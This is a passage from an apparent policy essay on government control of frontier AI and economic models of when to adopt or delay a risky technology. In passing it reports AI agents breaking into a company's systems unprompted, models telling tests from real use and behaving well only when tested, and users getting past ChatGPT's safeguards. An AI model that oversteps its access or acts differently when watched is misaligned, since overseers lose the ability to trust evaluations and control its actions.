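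He gives several reasons the process would be hard to reverse. Developers comply with informal requests because they fear something worse, so nobody tests the government's legal authority. His example is OpenAI, which delayed its GPT-5.6 models when the administration told it to. Once officials see every model before release, they can delay one by taking longer to test it. When the evidence is classified, outsiders can't challenge the decision, and intelligence agencies can claim that only they are qualified to make it. The government could also use the best AI to monitor chips and find developers that avoid its rules. States had no such tool when they tried and failed to restrict encryption.

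The case for government control is strong, and Leicht accepts much of it. AI agents have already broken into a company's systems without being told to, and models that are dangerous today will eventually run on ordinary computers. A developer can promise only that a jailbreak or theft is unlikely, which may not satisfy an official whose job is to prevent attacks. The end of Anthropic's pause commitment also strengthens the case, because if competition makes a safety promise too hard for one company to keep, a government can impose the same duty on every company.

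Events so far support Leicht only in part. The export controls of June 2026 fit the partial retreat he describes. They lasted less than three weeks, but Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier, and he thinks no sensible developer will again release a leading model without consulting the government. But the Diffusion Framework was dropped before it took effect, and access to Anthropic's strongest models has widened since April, although the highest tier involves the government.

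The government's power to use export controls on AI outlasted the Diffusion Framework, and a different administration used it on Fable 5 a year later. Powers may last longer than the rules made under them, because officials can use them for purposes that their creators did not have in mind. This is a problem for anyone who wants strong safeguards adopted quickly. An agency with the authority to block dangerous models can also use it to block harmless ones or to favour a company it likes, and a later government may keep the authority while dropping the safety standard.

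Leicht does not think outright opposition would work, so he proposes to spread the power more widely. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, whistleblowers to have more protection, and independent evaluators to be better than the NSA at testing models. He also wants Congress to pass a basic law soon, because legislatures that act during a crisis tend to give the executive more power. His example is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001.

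The history of that act also suggests that expiry dates offer limited protection. Congress set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

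## Whether to act now or learn first

The argument for urgency also assumes that people already know enough to choose good safety measures. If they don't, lasting measures will preserve their mistakes, and it may be worth waiting to learn more. Economists have modelled this choice and reached different answers, mainly because they assume different things about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

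### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that while a technology is new, people could change it easily and cheaply but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, firms and workers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge also proposed remedies, which writers who cite his dilemma often neglect, according to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. One is to keep several technical options open. Another is to prefer decisions that let people discover a mistake quickly and undo it easily. By that standard, a developer can take more risks with a classifier setting than with the release of model weights.

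Collingridge feared that a harmful technology would become entrenched while people waited. In describing the evidence dilemma, Bengio and colleagues also worry that governments that act early will entrench a bad policy.

Evidence about AI's harms is scarce for several reasons, and time alone will not fix all of them. Developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests private. Training a leading model costs too much for independent researchers to repeat it. A law that requires developers to report incidents, as California's does, addresses part of this problem. Legislators can sensibly adopt such a rule without knowing which harms AI will cause, since its purpose is to find out. They need to know much more before they ban a use or prescribe a particular guardrail.

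*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with forty years of regulation and finds it real but often manageable. Most of the successes involved new technologies that did harm in familiar ways. New engines, for example, emitted gases whose effects scientists understood, so regulators could catch up even though millions of dirty cars were already on the road. Nuclear power and aviation were harder to analyse, but a few skilled organisations ran them and could build in several layers of protection. Regulators did worse with harms that had new causes, harms that depended on how people changed their behaviour, and technologies with broad, poorly defined abilities.

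AI has features of both groups. A few companies run the leading closed models, much as a few operators run reactors. A person using AI to make a known poison also still needs familiar chemicals. But chatbots' effects on lonely teenagers depend on behaviour, and a general-purpose model's abilities are very broad and poorly defined. People may therefore know enough to restrict help with nerve agents but too little to write lasting rules for AI companions.

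### If people learn by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In a disaster, some sectors that switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater when the technology is more powerful.

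Their central assumption is that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is. As long as nothing happens, μ falls at the rate

dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ).

In their numerical example, the probability μ that a disaster is coming starts at 20%. The arrival rate λ is 5% a year, so a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average if one is coming. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Each sector should switch when its gain from the new technology exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. The sectors that could do the least damage switch first, and adoption speeds up as people become more confident. The technology reaches every sector after about 40 years.

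A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. When Acemoglu and Lensman raise the technology's growth advantage from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. This is because the potential damage grows faster too, and a short delay matters less when the benefits lie mostly in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

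The 40-year figure depends heavily on how fast people learn, so it should not be read as a forecast for AI. If a disaster would take two years to arrive on average instead of 20, the same formula gives full adoption in 11 to 12 years.

The model also supports treating sectors differently. Firms that bear only part of the damage switch too early, and sectors sometimes switch in the wrong order. For example, a social media company may profit from AI that spreads disinformation. A uniform tax delays every sector but cannot change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors choose freely when to switch, while barring the riskiest ones from switching until people know more. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Fable 5 with most of biology and chemistry blocked.

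They leave out guardrails that work within a sector, and acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

### If people learn from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that harm becomes visible only when people use AI, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and there is a 30% chance that it also does damage of 50 in each period of use. A planner who could learn nothing would expect to lose 5 per period (10 − 0.3 × 50) and would never adopt it. But if full use in the first period reveals whether AI does this damage, and the planner can then stop, the second period has an expected value of 7 (70% of 10). The expected total over both periods is 2, so the planner does better by adopting AI despite the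 expected loss in the first period.

Whether to act now or learn first depends on whether adoption can be reversed. If it can't, the effect of learning depends on whether the planner starts as an optimist or a pessimist. Gans calls a planner an optimist if the expected benefits exceed the expected damage on present information, and a pessimist if they don't. The table shows the effect of learning compared with a planner who expects to learn nothing.

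| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt more at first | Optimists adopt less at first; pessimists may adopt more |
| From research, without use | No effect | Optimists adopt less at first; no effect on pessimists |

Acemoglu and Lensman's case is in the bottom right. Many people who favor starting with wider use have the top left in mind, where a developer can withdraw a model or tighten its guardrails after problems appear. Publishing the model's weights moves the decision to the right-hand column.

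Gans thinks that studying a technology without deploying it works well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave in much the same way after release. It works less well when people react to the technology. Students might lose motivation when AI first disrupts their exams, then gain from personal tuition later, and a short trial would show only the loss of motivation.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. Some side effects may appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the firm is learning or how far its interests differ from society's. The regulator never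 has a reason to abandon the policy later. An earlier design, in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experiments.

The proof assumes the regulator can measure scale and enforce the cap. For AI, scale might mean the number of users, the computing power used in training or the model's freedom to act. A cap on one would not necessarily limit the others, and nobody could enforce a cap on the number of users once a model's weights were public.

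### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. Let g be the yearly growth that AI brings, δ the yearly chance that it ends humanity, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep using AI as long as

δ × v ≤ g.

Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. Jones then uses two hypothetical risk figures to illustrate the choice. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the loss from that risk is 6%, which is less than the growth, so society should continue; at a 2% risk the loss rises to 12%, and society should stop at once.

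As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. With a 1% risk, society should stop when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Assumption about extra consumption | Years of AI growth | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same well-being | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
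| Its value falls faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |

In a second model, society accepts or rejects a single gamble. With the same risk aversion of 2, and AI that raises growth from 2% to 10%, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, society should accept a risk of up to 29%, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

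In these models, nobody learns anything and the risk never falls. Jones notes that it may be better to delay until safety work has made AI less dangerous. The models are therefore more useful for judging what is at stake than for deciding when to act.

### A two-period example

Suppose that deploying a technology everywhere earns 10 per period for two periods. There is a 10% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case deploying it immediately causes a single loss of 150 that stopping later does not undo.

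| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy everywhere at once | 20 − 10% × 150 | 5 |
| Wait one period, and the truth emerges anyway | 90% × 10 | 9 |
| Wait one period, but only use reveals the truth | Never deploy | 0 |
| Deploy in a fifth of sectors first | 2 − 10% × 30 + 90% × 10 | 8 |
| Deploy everywhere at once with a guardrail | 19 − 10% × 30 | 16 |

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the truth emerges even without deployment, in which case waiting is worth 9 and immediate deployment is worth 5. Gans assumes that only use can reveal the truth, so waiting achieves nothing. Deployment after one period would then bring a benefit of 10 and an expected loss of 15, so nobody would deploy.

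Starting with a fifth of sectors also limits the possible loss to a fifth, or 30. If the trial goes well, the other sectors adopt the technology in the second period. The value of 8 assumes that the trial sectors stop using the technology if it proves harmful. If they kept using it because the damage was already done, the value would be 8.2.

The trial must also be informative. Suppose that a trial of a harmful technology reveals the harm only some of the time, and that people expand deployment whenever they see no harm. The trial is then better than immediate deployment only if it would reveal the harm at least about 70% of the time. A trial in offices might reveal bad advice that often but miss a rare kind of misuse.

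The guardrail in the last row costs 5% of the benefit, which lowers the earnings from 20 to 19. It prevents 80% of the loss, which lowers the loss from 150 to 30. Immediate deployment is then worth 16, more than any other plan in the table. If the guardrail prevents a share s of the loss instead, immediate deployment is worth

19 − 15 × (1 − s).

This is more than 9, the value of waiting for free information, when s is greater than one third. People who know their guardrail is this good can choose well without knowing whether the technology is harmful, but developers don't know s for real guardrails.

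The best choice also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were 1,500, immediate deployment with the guardrail would be worth −11, while waiting for free information would still be worth 9. If we could learn the truth only through use, the best plan would be a trial with the guardrail in a fifth of sectors, worth about 5. The case for deploying everywhere with guardrails is therefore much stronger when the risk is ordinary cybercrime than when it is a possible pandemic.

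Expected values also don't show the spread of outcomes. With the original loss of 150, the guardrail has a 90% chance of a gain of 19 and a 10% chance of a net loss of 11, whereas waiting for free information never leads to a loss. A cautious person might prefer to wait even though waiting has a lower average.

The example has no rival developers. If a competitor will release a similar model without a guardrail, a company that waits may give up the benefit and prevent little of the loss. The example also leaves out any improvement in guardrails during the wait, which would make waiting more attractive. It treats the 10% as known, although experts disagree widely about such figures. And it adds everyone's gains and losses together, so a loss to people who never used the technology counts the same as a loss to those who profited from it.

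### What deployment teaches developers

Real use has revealed failures that developers missed in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute mentions two, neither of which did much damage. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers hadn't expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns. The other failure involved Gemini's image generator, which Google seems never to have tested on historical figures.

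Bengio and colleagues describe research on medical models that did well on benchmarks but gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. In another study, researchers trained models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores hardly changed. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that some harms appear only in deployment. But researchers found the errors in the second study through an experiment, so better tests could have caught them before release.

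Anthropic improved Fable 5's biology classifier after the launch, which gives some support to learning from use. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from real traffic and how much from expert advice and artificial examples, which did not require a launch. Learning from use can also come too late, as Anthropic's ban on the missile developers in Yemen did.

Experience with using a model teaches people least about the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model carries a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it carries none. Three years without a catastrophe should lower the 20% only to 19.5%. Developers can learn more from near misses, such as a jailbreak that a tester reports before anyone misuses it, than from the absence of catastrophes. This is a reason to require incident reports early.

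Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a model may behave well in tests before release but not afterward. If this problem gets worse, Gans's assumption will fit AI better and Acemoglu and Lensman's less well.

People draw opposite conclusions from the failures of testing. Gans sees a reason to adopt reversible AI sooner, and Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly argues for small experiments instead of a pause. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* also cites the Bing chatbot, and adds that users got past ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release. But it concludes that governments should decide which systems are too dangerous to build, because an unreleased model can still do harm, for instance if somebody steals it.

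The disagreement is mostly about which harms to expect. If a chatbot insults its users, they complain at once and the developer can fix it, so learning from use works well. It works very badly for a stolen model that can design a virus, because the developer can't fix the stolen copy.

### What delay costs

The benefits lost to delay are hard to measure because people rarely know how a model they couldn't use would have helped them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI had raised US labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points by August 2024. By that estimate, a year without generative AI would have reduced US output by less than 1%, and delaying one improved model by a month would have reduced it by far less. Today's models are much stronger, so the losses from delay are probably larger now.

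A delay can do more harm than it first appears to. If a hospital would have spent three months on approvals anyway, holding back a model for those months may not harm its patients. But if the delay also pushes back every later step by three months, the patients lose three months of the model's full benefit, which may be much larger than the benefit in the first three months.

If a developer holds back a chatbot designed for mental health, someone on a long waiting list for therapy could lose help. Bengio and colleagues report that such chatbots bring small to moderate improvements in depression and are available at any hour. However, both specialised and general models have responded inconsistently to simulated prompts about suicide, so an early release could also hurt some of the people it was meant to help.

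The mere prospect of stricter rules can slow innovation. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. A drop in patents doesn't measure how many patients went without a useful implant or how many avoided a faulty one.

Jones's assumption about death rates gives a rough upper limit on the number of lives that delaying AI could lose. If AI could cut the world's yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which no current model comes close to doing, each year of delay would mean about 40 million more deaths in a population of 8 billion. Even then, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than it would lose if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. To do that, the delay would have to produce safety work that reduces the danger rather than just postponing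 it. People who also count future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Those who think AI poses no risk of extinction would count only the 40 million deaths.
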